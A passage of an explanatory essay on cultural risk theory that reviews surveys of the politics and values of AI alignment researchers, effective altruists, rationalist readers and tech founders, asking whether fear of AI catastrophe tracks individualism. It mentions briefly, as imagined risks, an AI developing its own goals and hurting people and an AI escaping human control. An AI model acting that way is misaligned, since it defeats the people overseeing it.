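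Kahan's main evidence for this mechanism is the white male effect, the tendency of white men in America to rate many kinds of hazards as less serious than women and minorities do. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), by Donald Braman, Kahan and colleagues, proposed that the effect comes from men whose status depends on the activities being criticized as dangerous. In a traditional hierarchy, white men gain standing by running industry and government, so the claim that industry poisons the air threatens their status. Women with hierarchical views gain standing mainly at home, so they have less to lose from the claim.

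A survey of 1,800 Americans supported this. The racial difference in concern about environmental risks persisted when the researchers controlled for income, education and political ideology, but disappeared when they took worldviews into account. The difference between men and women also disappeared once they accounted for the extremely low concern of hierarchical white men. Egalitarian white men were not unusually unconcerned. The number of white men in a field is therefore a poor reason to expect its members to be relaxed about technology. However, the survey can't show that the hierarchical men were defending their status rather than drawing on different information or experience.

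### Reading the same two paragraphs

A new technology offers a cleaner test, because people have had little time to choose sides. In December 2006, more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. That month, Kahan, Braman and colleagues gave about 1,500 people a short definition of it and asked whether its benefits outweighed its risks (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008). About 350 others read the definition and two further paragraphs before answering, one listing benefits such as stronger materials and better medical treatment, and the other listing risks such as harmful particles in the lungs and invisible monitoring devices.

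Among participants given only the definition, hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 on a four-point scale, where higher scores favour the benefits, and egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.73. Among those who read the paragraphs, the averages were 2.81 and 2.57. The same balanced text apparently pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Egalitarian individualists barely differed between the two conditions (2.56 and 2.60).

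The resulting gap was only about a quarter of a point. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* presents it more dramatically, reporting that 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Those percentages were simulated from a statistical model rather than counted from answers. The divergence between hierarchists and egalitarians as a whole was also significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally accept. A companion paper, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues' *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, found that people's emotional reactions explained more of the variation in their views than anything else did.

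The experiment also tested the common hope that people will like a technology once they know more about it. Of those who had already heard at least something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits were greater than its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But these people were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and guns, and reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Kahan and colleagues found that individualists were more likely to have learned about it beforehand. They estimated that a strongly individualist white man with a doctorate had a 63% chance of being familiar with the subject. So people who seek out a new technology tend to be less worried to begin with, which makes the fear among AI researchers harder to explain.

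### Deciding who is an expert

Most people cannot check a claim about reactor waste themselves, so they rely on experts. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Braman asked people to imagine a friend who wanted to read up on climate change, nuclear power or carrying concealed handguns and needed advice about an author. Each author had a doctorate from one elite university, held a post at another and was a member of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied only a short extract from the author's book, in which the author described the risk as either high or low. People were much more likely to call the author a trustworthy expert when the extract matched the position typical of their worldview.

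Over the years, such judgements should leave opposed groups with different ideas of what most scientists think. A large representative survey in the same project found this difference. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians both misjudged the Academy's published position whenever it went against the view favoured on their side, and neither group saw itself as defying science. If this bias were very strong, telling people about a scientific consensus should drive them further apart, but critics point out that experiments on climate change have mostly not found this effect. The bias can have more influence where eminent researchers really disagree, as they do about AI catastrophe.

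The vaccine experiment showed that the messenger matters too. The vaccine protects against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, and several American states were considering making it compulsory for schoolgirls. Some of the 1,500 participants read arguments for and against it from invented experts, each shown with a name and face. When each argument came from the side that people expected, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians became more divided. When the experts swapped sides, the division shrank, and individualists and communitarians even reversed positions.

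Individualists were initially more worried about this vaccine than communitarians were. Kahan attributes this to individualists' dislike of compulsory public health measures. Individualism can therefore produce alarm about a product of science when the state promotes it.

### More skill, slightly more division

The climate survey measured skill with evidence using fourteen mathematical problems and eight questions on basic science. Some of the problems were hard; only 12% of respondents worked out that a ball costs five cents if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more. If ignorance were behind the public dispute, or if people who are good with evidence relied less on their group, the two sides should have been closer together among high scorers.

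As scores for science literacy and numeracy rose, concern about climate change went up among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and down among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), which widened the gap between them. Kahan and colleagues suggest that skilled people are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining the rest away, though they say that this interpretation needs experiments. The widening was slight, and allowing for it raised the share of variation in concern that the statistical model accounted for from 30% to 31%.

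The pattern was different for nuclear power, which high scorers in both camps feared less than low scorers did, although the decline was steeper among hierarchical individualists. In a model with both skill and worldview, skill had a coefficient of −0.27 and individualism −0.12. Cultural theory built much of its case on nuclear power, yet technical knowledge was more strongly associated with lower fear of it than individualism was.

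### How much worldviews explain

Psychologists often report the strength of an influence as the share of variance it explains. This is roughly how much of the variation in people's answers would disappear if everyone had the same score on that factor. For a single factor, the share equals the square of the correlation, so a factor with a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variance.

Sjöberg thought cultural theorists had oversold their results. Dake had reported only correlations between one scale and one concern at a time, and had left out several hazards that showed no significant relationship. In later, mainly European work, all the worldview scales together explained about 5% of the variance in perceived risk. Some defenders blamed poor scales, but correcting for the scales' unreliability raised the figure only to 7%.

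In the psychometric approach, the main competitor to cultural theory, Slovic and others explain fear by the perceived qualities of a hazard, such as whether it is dreaded or unfamiliar. This approach did better than cultural theory at explaining perceived risk, but by less than its supporters believed. Sjöberg estimated in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996) that it explained about 20% of the variation. It had looked stronger because its supporters analysed average ratings for each hazard, which removes most of the disagreement between people.

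*Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (Xue, Hine and colleagues, 2014) pooled 67 results from 15,660 respondents. Perceived environmental risk correlated with egalitarianism at 0.25, hierarchy at −0.18 and individualism at −0.17, and hardly at all with fatalism. The first three correlations were in the direction cultural theory predicts, but individualism alone explained only about 3% of the variance in perceived risk.

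Nearly all of the 30% in the American climate survey came from worldviews, since mathematical and scientific skill explained only 1% by itself. But climate change is one of the most politically divided subjects in the United States, and Kahan's group built its scales for Americans. For nuclear power in the same survey, worldviews added only six percentage points. Xue and colleagues likewise found that the strength of the relationship depended on the hazard, the country and the scale. The American climate estimate may therefore be far too high for a subject on which the political sides do not yet have settled positions.

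Dake's scales may also add little to ordinary left-right measures of political opinion. In Fresno, Sjöberg compared them with a list of twenty policies that sorts people into liberals and conservatives, and the two measures had almost the same pattern of correlations with 36 social concerns. The sample, though, was a small group of churchgoers, most of them liberal and well educated.

Kahan's scales did better in the national climate survey. The typical hierarchical individualist was only slightly conservative and the typical egalitarian communitarian only slightly liberal. Yet they rated climate risk at 3.15 and 7.4 out of 10, a wider gap than political views alone would predict between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. So Kahan's worldviews probably explain some differences in perceived risk that party politics doesn't, at least in America.

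Kahan's American worldview scales are less reliable and less predictive outside the United States, so Lord (2018) developed British ones in a Cardiff doctoral thesis, *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*. In a representative British sample of 1,533 people, the new scales broadly predicted perceived risks in the expected directions. AI researchers come from many countries, so a study that gave them all Kahan's American items might misclassify many of them.

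### Whether worldviews cause the fears

None of the experiments so far changed anyone's worldview. Kahan's group varied the information, or the person delivering it, and compared how people with different values responded. The results are good evidence that values, or something closely tied to them, affect how people take in a claim, but they don't show that becoming more egalitarian would make someone more afraid of reactors. Fear of industrial accidents might instead have turned some people against big business, or a university education might have produced both attitudes.

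To settle whether worldviews cause fears, a researcher has to change people's worldviews and see whether their fears change too. Lord tried this in an experiment with 594 people. One group was reminded of their own mortality and then read material meant to make them more egalitarian. The reminder was included because some psychologists think that the thought of death makes people hold more tightly to whatever values they are shown. Afterwards, the group was no more egalitarian than the control group, and its views of risk were no different. Because the treatment didn't change people's worldviews, the result is not evidence against cultural theory. It may just mean that a few minutes of reading can't change values that people have held for years.

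Kahan has suggested another experiment to test the rival view that worldviews belong to settings rather than people. Researchers would randomly assign people to places such as a nuclear plant, a university or a trading floor and see whether their fears changed, though Kahan doubted they would.

### What a correlation of −0.3 allows

Suppose that individualism has a correlation of −0.3 with concern about some technology, and that both traits are normally distributed. This correlation is close to the figure for climate change in the American survey and much stronger than the average of −0.17 that Xue and colleagues found. Individualism would then explain 9% of the variance in concern. About 35% of the most individualist quarter of the population would be more worried than the median person, compared with 65% of the least individualist quarter. Both figures would be 50% if there were no correlation.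 At the average correlation of −0.17, the figure for the most individualist quarter would be 41%.

A difference between 35% and 65% is large enough to shape a public debate, even though 9% sounds small. But more than a third of strong individualists are on the worried side, and explaining each of them does not require a special theory.

A weak correlation between individualism and worry still leaves some strong individualists among the most worried people. If the two traits were unrelated in a population of 1,000, we would expect 25 of the 250 strongest individualists to be among the 100 most worried people. A correlation of −0.3 reduces that to about 11. Even a long list of libertarians who fear AI catastrophe therefore does not refute cultural theory. A defender of the theory also cannot explain one sceptic's calm by that person's love of free markets, because a correlation this weak is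 a poor guide to any one person's views.

Testing the theory on AI researchers is harder still if most of them are individualists. Suppose they all came from the most individualist quarter of the population and were otherwise typical of it. Their individualism would vary so little that the correlation among them would shrink from −0.3 to about −0.15. A survey would need roughly 350 respondents to have a good chance of detecting it, and a smaller one could easily find no relationship even if the theory were right.

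## What the worried technologists believe about politics

Kahan's questions would be the ideal way to find out whether the people who fear AI catastrophe are individualists, but most of the available surveys asked for a political label instead, such as "liberal" or "libertarian". The surveys also covered four groups that commentators often treat as one: alignment researchers, effective altruists, readers of rationalist websites, and technology workers and founders in general. Only the alignment researchers work on the danger for a living. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals, most readers of the websites have jobs outside AI, and a job in technology implies no particular view of AI catastrophe.

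### Alignment researchers

The closest thing to a political survey of the worried researchers is a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. The company recruited about 125 alignment researchers through posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning that hosted much of the early debate on AI catastrophe. It gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Participants worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and various independent safety groups, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

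About 55% of the sample called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. The rest chose various other labels, many of which they wrote in themselves. Even if all of the rest were libertarians, they would make up only about 42% of the sample.

With so few respondents, chance alone could move the 55% by nine points either way. One reader also suspected that the survey had attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their alignment work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. That answers the complaint about experience, but people who don't read the two forums would still have missed the survey.

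AE Studio also measured alignment researchers' moral values, using a questionnaire that scores people on traditionalism, compassion and liberty. The researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Their liberty scores formed roughly a bell curve, so knowing that someone works on alignment is little help in guessing how much they value liberty. A field full of committed individualists should have had scores bunched near the top. The researchers did value liberty more than a comparison group of about 250 effective altruists outside the field, but about 80% of that group were progressive.

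AE Studio trained a statistical model to predict from researchers' personality and values who would support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and their liberty score was the most useful input. More than 60% of the researchers supported such a slowdown, but AE Studio did not report whether those who valued liberty most were for or against it.

### Effective altruists

Many alignment researchers belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Preventing AI catastrophe is one of its main causes. Of the 2,078 people who volunteered to answer the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose "libertarian". The libertarian share was higher in the movement's early years and has changed little recently.

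Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so the organisers cannot tell how representative the sample is. They suspect that less committed members were less likely to answer. Still, respondents on the left outnumber libertarians by almost ten to one, and only an extraordinary bias would reverse that.

The figures cover the whole movement, however, and its members prioritize different causes. The effective altruists in AE Studio's comparison group rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, although they expected other members to put AI first. The members who worry most about AI could be more or less libertarian than the rest.

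### Readers of rationalist websites

LessWrong is the centre of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better and often discuss AI. Volunteers run a yearly census of its readers, which they advertise mostly on the site. Libertarians are much more common among respondents than among effective altruists. The percentages below are shares of those who answered the question about politics.

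| Census | Respondents | Liberal | Libertarian | Social democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 186 | 27.3% | 33.9% | 16.4% |
| 2023 | 558 | 32.3% | 25.2% | 22.3% |
| 2024 | 279 | 36.4% | 27.5% | 17.8% |

*2022 Survey Results* is the only one of the three reports in which libertarians came first. This is more likely due to the small sample than to that year's write-in option, which the organiser of the later censuses suspected had taken votes from "liberal". With about 165 answers, the libertarian share could easily be seven points too high or too low. Only ten people wrote in their own label, fewer than the eleven by which libertarians led liberals. Across all three years, roughly a quarter to a third of respondents were libertarians.

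These readers are not a sample of AI researchers. In the 2024 census, 15% worked or studied in AI, and 24% (only 62 people) considered themselves members of the AI alignment community. The published results do not list that group's politics separately.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, has many of the same readers and ran a much larger survey. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents, of whom only 12.7% identified fully as rationalists, though another 43.6% said "sorta". Only 7.4% viewed Donald Trump favourably. Respondents also gave their opinion on existential risk from AI, so the data could show whether libertarian readers are more or less concerned than liberal ones.

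Nobody seems to have published that comparison for this survey or any of the others, although data are available. About 5,500 readers of Astral Codex Ten let Alexander release their answers, except those to some political questions that might have got people into trouble, and AE Studio also released its raw data. Until someone does the analysis, a high libertarian share and a high level of concern in the same community prove very little, because the libertarians may not be the ones who are concerned.

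### Technology workers and founders

Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling studied the politics of American tech workers and called them liberal and anti-establishment. *Unique values among workers in tech*, the Swedish Institute for Future Studies' account of their research, says employers will have to heed their employees' liberal values. In the institute's *Why AI is so alert to racism*, Strimling describes these workers as a new middle-class layer that uses its privileged position within capitalism to reform it, a description few libertarians would apply to themselves.

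The pattern is less clear in Europe. *The high-tech elite* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) used the European Social Survey from 2012 to 2020 to compare tech workers' values with other people's. The tech workers valued openness to change, individualism and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people), and cared less for conservative values. But they differed a good deal among themselves and were not a completely distinct group. Tech workers outside the United States tend to share the cultural liberalism of American tech workers, but not their economic views or their hostility to the establishment.

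Founders, by reputation, fit the libertarian stereotype best. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) tested the stereotype in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. In February 2017, they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of the 691 who replied, they analysed the 603 who were American citizens or residents. Most were millionaires.

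The founders were liberal on most subjects. Three quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, 82% wanted universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and 76% supported raising taxes on incomes above $250,000. But they resembled Republican donors on regulation. Eighty-two percent thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, 74% wanted unions to have less influence, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. No other group in the study combined support for redistribution with such strong opposition to regulation.

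Broockman and colleagues also asked whether people would like to live in a society where the government provided only defence and police and left everyone free to earn what they could. Only 23.5% of the founders agreed, compared with 43.8% of Democrats and 62.5% of Republicans in the general public. Many of those Democrats probably agreed with the sentiment without considering that it would mean abolishing state pensions and public schools, so the question is a poor way to count libertarians. It is still useful for comparing groups, and the founders were less drawn to the idea than the public was.

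These answers are almost a decade old, and some famous founders have moved to the right since then. The views may also have little to do with running a company, since computer science students at Stanford already held many of them, while biology students did not.

### Where staff of AI companies send their money

Donations can help check what people say in surveys, because they cost money and American campaigns must report the larger ones. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing* reports that staff of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI gave $2.02 million to Democrats and $274,000 to Republicans from April to June 2026. The foundation is a conservative newswire, but the article uses federal filings.

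Two gifts, of $500,000 and $200,000, made up a third of the Democratic total. Both went to a committee supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Bores was running against other Democrats in a primary, so a gift to him is better evidence of a donor's views on AI than of party loyalty. Without the two gifts, Democrats would still have received about 83% of the money that went to either party. AnthroPAC, a committee that Anthropic's employees fund, gave slightly more to Republicans than to Democrats.

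The donors are also few. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic staff by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies that only about 70 of the company's thousands of employees gave. At OpenAI, many of the largest donors seemed to work on AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a running tally, lists $5.29 million from individual employees to political organisations concerned with AI. Six contributions to one group, Public First, make up $3.15 million of that total.

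Public First supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Public First's super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff. Amodei gave $1 million. Gold (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Anthropic itself had given $20 million to the wider organisation early in the year, while OpenAI told its employees that it would make no such donations.

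On the other side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $50 million to a pro-Trump super PAC and to Leading the Future, which opposes state regulation of AI, according to Mission Local. An affiliate of Leading the Future then spent $6 million against Bores, while 16 OpenAI employees gave $86,000 directly to his campaign, which suggests that the politics of a company's leaders don't reliably indicate those of its staff.

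This evidence suggests that the employees who are worried enough about AI to donate money because of it mostly support Democrats and want more regulation. It cannot show what the typical worried employee thinks, since most gave nothing, and a libertarian who is worried about AI might see no candidate worth donating to.

### Why people still think of them as libertarians

The image has some basis in history. In the 1990s, people discussed superhuman AI on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts whose founders were openly libertarian. Later, the libertarian investor Peter Thiel was an early funder of the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, had helped found. LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, and libertarians are still far more common there than in most places.

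Prominent founders have probably done more to spread the libertarian image. Broockman and Malhotra say in an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business that founders look like libertarians on regulation but are very liberal on trade, tax and social issues. Journalists mostly write about the industry's politics when it is fighting a new rule, so they see the one subject on which the stereotype holds. Malhotra complained in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* that pundits equate the valley's ideology with libertarianism, although more than 75% of the founders had rejected it. Ferenstein recalls in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics* that people met the findings with "considerable confusion".

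Someone who pictures the typical worried researcher as a libertarian is therefore combining three groups. The founders dislike regulation, the forum readers call themselves libertarians, and the alignment researchers fear an AI catastrophe.

### What a label leaves out

Even an accurate count of libertarians would not show whether worried researchers are individualists, because people who share that label can want quite different societies. The 2022 LessWrong census asked respondents to rate their support for a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The average was 3.7. So some of the libertarians, who were a third of the sample, did not strongly oppose this large new government programme. If they had all answered 1, the average could not have reached 3.7 even if everyone else had answered 5.

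Party affiliation is no better a guide to political views. Of those who answered a question about American parties in that census, 36 chose the Democrats and one chose the Libertarian Party. Most of the founders were Democrats too, but their views on unions and regulation were not what one would expect from Democrats.

Individualists can also choose political labels that don't suggest individualism. In the 2024 census, 61% of those who answered wanted power in society to be more dispersed, more than twice the share who called themselves libertarian. Individualists and egalitarians both dislike rank, so either could give that answer. An American who dislikes both inherited privilege and government interference might well choose "progressive" and still score as an individualist on Kahan's scales.

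### How much of the premise survives

Most of the worried researchers are technophiles, but the evidence suggests that most are not libertarians. Libertarians are a minority among alignment researchers, a small minority among effective altruists, and at most a third of LessWrong's readers. Whether the worried researchers are individualists is harder to judge. The closest anyone has come to measuring individualism in this group is the alignment researchers' liberty scores, which suggest that the field has some strong individualists and many people who are not individualists at all.

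If those individualists are like the founders, they dislike regulation but hold egalitarian views on wealth and social issues. That is close to Kahan's egalitarian individualist, although the founders' support for universal health care doesn't fit that type well. Strongly egalitarian individualists were not unusually calm about nuclear power, so cultural cognition gives no reason to expect them to be calm about AI. Many of the other progressives in the field may be egalitarians who have little trust in large companies, and Douglas and Wildavsky would have expected them to be afraid.

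The puzzle is then smaller than it first appeared, and applies mainly to the libertarian minority and any hierarchical individualists among the worried. But none of these surveys compared worried AI researchers with unworried ones, as a fair test must. The unworried may be just as progressive and just as divided about liberty.

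## What worldviews predict about attitudes to AI

Several studies of attitudes to AI have compared the values of worried and unworried people, but nearly all covered jobs, inequality or everyday use rather than catastrophe. Risk researchers first made this comparison among nuclear scientists and toxicologists to see whether values still divide people who know roughly the same facts.

### Scientists who study the same hazard

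*Politics and scientific expertise*, the 1993 survey in which life scientists saw more nuclear risk than physicists did, also compared its 1,011 scientists and engineers by employer. Whatever their field, those at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than did business consultants and those at federal organisations or private laboratories. The difference could reflect different values, but a job can also change what people believe, and people with certain beliefs look for certain jobs.

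Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, measured values directly. They surveyed 872 scientists at four American national laboratories, two of which did nuclear weapons research, and 865 scientists who belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has taken part in disputes over nuclear safety since 1969. They asked how very small doses of radiation affect cancer rates, on which the evidence was inconclusive. The scientists could answer that doses below some threshold do almost no harm, that harm rises in proportion to the dose, or that small doses do more harm than their size suggests. They then said which of these answers regulators should assume when setting safety standards.

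About 70% of the laboratory scientists and 48% of the Union's members thought a threshold most likely. But roughly half of each group wanted regulators to assume more danger than they believed there was, and fewer than 1% wanted them to assume less. Among scientists who held the same belief about the facts, egalitarians were more likely to want regulators to make the most cautious assumption. Whether the scientists called themselves liberal or conservative made no detectable difference. By one rough measure, everything Barke and colleagues asked about accounted for 17% of the variation in these choices, so most of the disagreement had other sources. They did not measure individualism.

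Egalitarian values therefore affected what scientists wanted done about an uncertain danger, even after accounting for how likely they thought it was. The same could happen with AI. Two researchers might both put the chance of extinction at 5%, yet one might want to halt development while the other carries on. A survey would have to measure both probability estimates and policy preferences to show that difference. With only the policy answers, readers could mistake it for a disagreement about facts.

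Paul Slovic and others found signs that values also affect technical judgements. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a survey of Canadian toxicologists and members of the public, the toxicologists' judgements varied with their worldview, gender and affiliation. Such differences can exist in a profession that is generally calm about chemical risks. *Evaluating chemical risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996), a similar British survey, analysed 312 questionnaires and found that toxicologists thought most chemical hazards posed little risk, except cigarettes and asbestos.

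### Egalitarians who liked AI

In the spring of 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether worldviews predict attitudes to AI, published as *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a master's-level AI course at Georgia Tech. Most of the students already had technical jobs, though only about 12% worked directly in AI. Everyone answered questions on individualism and egalitarianism adapted from Kahan's scales, and others on risk aversion and distrust of new technology. They then said whether AI would benefit them and society, whether people should use it and manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it.

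The students were much keener than the public on using AI, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, and they distrusted technology less. They were also about half a standard deviation less individualist than the public and a quarter of a standard deviation more egalitarian. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of the students were more individualist than the average adult. This is direct evidence that a group can be unusually fond of technology without being unusually individualist. It is not conclusive for AI researchers, because few of the students were AI researchers. In addition, more than a third of those in the degree programme were neither American citizens nor permanent residents, and these students may have read questions about the proper role of government differently.

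Among the public, individualists were more supportive of using AI, as both cultural theory and cultural cognition predict. But egalitarians were more supportive too, and both groups were more likely than others to expect AI to benefit them personally. In research on nuclear power and climate change, egalitarians are usually more alarmed than others. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies. For example, an egalitarian might prefer a hiring program that ignores applicants' accents to a manager who is influenced by them. The researchers add that developers increasingly recognise that such systems can be biased themselves.

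The wording of the scales may also have contributed. The researchers had dropped items on which agreement would lower a person's score, because those items performed badly in pilot surveys. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would therefore score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and would also say that they support AI. Two other results fit this explanation. Risk-averse people were also more favourable to AI, which is hard to explain otherwise. Individualism and egalitarianism are normally negatively correlated, but the correlation was much weaker among the public than among the students until the researchers removed people who had failed attention checks. However, most of the other results changed little after that removal, so the egalitarians' support may well be real.

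It is harder to say how much worldviews mattered. The statistical model accounted for 26% of the variation in how much people expected society to benefit from AI, but only 11% after the researchers removed the influence of all four values. That 15-percentage-point difference is large by the standards of this research. But one of those values was distrust of technology, measured with items such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Anyone who agrees with that is unlikely to expect much good from AI, whatever they think about markets or equality. The difference is therefore weak evidence of how much individualism and egalitarianism explain by themselves.

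O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not examine combinations of values. If the effects of egalitarianism and individualism simply add up, Kahan's egalitarian individualists would have been among the strongest supporters of AI in 2021. That would make the fear among such people a little more puzzling than the nuclear data did, since strongly egalitarian individualists were not unusually calm about reactors. But people can support using AI without being confident that it will never cause a catastrophe. The definition of AI that respondents read mentioned spam filters, factories and skin cancer diagnosis, and a person could welcome all of these and still fear what more capable systems might do.

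### Liberal AI scientists saw more risk

*Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in the United States who had published on AI. About 8% of the 29,655 people invited in March and April 2022 answered, and the analysis covers 2,199 of those who did. Roughly half were in computer and information science, and many of the others were engineers or medical researchers. They rated how likely AI was to bring four benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy, and four harms: greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and lost jobs. Bao then sorted them statistically into five groups based on their patterns of answers.

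The political scores in the table run from 1 (most liberal) to 5 (most conservative).

| Expected effects of AI | Share of scientists | Economic views | Social views |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit, low risk | 23% | 2.84 | 2.43 |
| High benefit, high risk | 41% | 2.65 | 2.18 |
| Medium benefit, medium risk | 9% | 2.69 | 2.26 |
| Low to medium benefit and risk | 6% | 2.66 | 2.37 |
| Low benefit, high risk | 21% | 2.26 | 1.78 |

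The scientists who expected high risk and low benefit were the most liberal on both economic and social issues. They were about 0.6 standard deviations more liberal on each than the most enthusiastic group. The community surveys lacked this comparison of worried and unworried people inside the field, and the result is what cultural theory would predict if the liberals were also more egalitarian. But the enthusiasts, though less liberal than their colleagues, were also slightly left of centre, and most were not free-market conservatives.

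The relationship was also modest. Bao's model of perceived risk explained 4.6 percentage points more of the variation when it included economic and social views and two measures of trust in science. Attention to political news predicted the scientists' perceived risk better than either economic or social views did. People who follow politics may read more about the harm AI does, so part of the apparent effect of values may come from what they have read.

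The items on the risk scale matter more. None of the four harms was extinction or loss of control, and three are common concerns of the left. The belief that AI will worsen inequality is already close to an egalitarian complaint, so it is unsurprising that liberals scored higher. A libertarian who thought AI would probably kill everyone, but expected little effect on wages or liberties before then, could have ended up in the most enthusiastic group.

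One of Bao's questions was closer to the dispute over catastrophe. Respondents rated their agreement that advancing AI quickly was more important than protecting society from its unknown risks, with 5 as the strongest agreement. The enthusiasts averaged 2.70, and the high-risk, low-benefit group, which was more liberal, averaged 1.83. The more liberal group was therefore more cautious about unknown dangers too, although the enthusiasts also leaned towards caution.

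The largest group in the survey, 41% of the scientists, expected both high benefits and high risks. Its members were politically close to the average for the field. Many of the AI researchers who answered the later AI Impacts survey were also hopeful about AI but took extreme outcomes seriously. If this combination is so common among researchers whose politics are typical of their field, worldviews may not be needed to explain it.

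### Conservatives who were uneasy about AI

Outside the field, the political pattern can reverse. Castelo and Ward (2021) reported five experiments in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, they asked 400 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks how comfortable they would be relying on AI to diagnose diseases, to drive cars, and in general. Social conservatives were less comfortable with all three. With age, gender, income and education held constant, the standardised coefficients were between −0.13 and −0.19, so the differences were consistent but small. In later experiments, they found a political difference only for tasks with serious consequences.

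Castelo and Ward attribute the pattern to conservatives' greater sensitivity to threats. This doesn't contradict Bao's results. Bao's respondents had chosen to work on AI, so probably few of them found new technology unsettling, whatever their politics. The two studies also involve different harms. People who dislike the idea of a self-driving car are worried about a crash, which isn't a left-wing concern in the way that inequality is.

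O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found a similar reluctance in their much larger sample. Conservative respondents were less keen on using AI but also less keen on government regulation of it. They were more favourable than other people to two uses, autonomous weapons and software that predicts where crime will occur. In cultural theory, hierarchists accept a dangerous technology if a proper authority has charge of it, and conservatives tend to trust the authority of soldiers and police officers. Individualists, by contrast, supported AI more generally. Conservatism and individualism both go with lower concern about nuclear power, but they had opposite associations with support for using AI, so a researcher who substituted political conservatism for individualism would have got the wrong answer.

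Castelo and Ward's first experiment is also one of the few that mentioned anything like AI catastrophe. Before answering, participants read that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt people. Conservatism was only weakly related to how risky they thought it was to rely on AI in general (0.08, not statistically significant). This only hints that fear of runaway AI has little to do with conservatism, because everyone read the same text and it also discussed job losses.

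### Women, minorities and the catastrophe question

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Overall, 36% of respondents agreed, compared with 46% of women and 53% of researchers from underrepresented minorities.

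This resembles the white male effect, which Kahan's group traced to men with hierarchical values. The metasurvey did not measure worldviews, so it cannot show whether the same mechanism applies. The respondents may also have imagined different events, such as an AI system escaping human control or a government letting a faulty program run its weapons. The subgroups were small, and agreeing that something is plausible does not imply a particular probability.

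The white male effect did not appear among Bao's AI scientists. Men expected more benefit than their colleagues did, but they did not see significantly less risk after Bao controlled for other characteristics. The racial difference was the opposite of what the effect predicts. White scientists made up 69% of the group that expected high risk and low benefit, but 54% of the enthusiasts, while Asian scientists made up 20% of the first group and 35% of the second. Bao did not control for politics when comparing the groups by race, so the white scientists may have been more worried because they were more liberal.

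### Party differences in 2025 and 2026

All of these surveys took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when most people had never had a conversation with an AI system. Newer data cover the public better than they cover researchers. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults and breaks down some of the answers by party.

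| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | 48.7% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| AI is very or extremely beneficial for society | 27.1% | 20.0% | 29.0% |
| Support federal funding for AI research | 54.3% | 39.2% | 44.6% |

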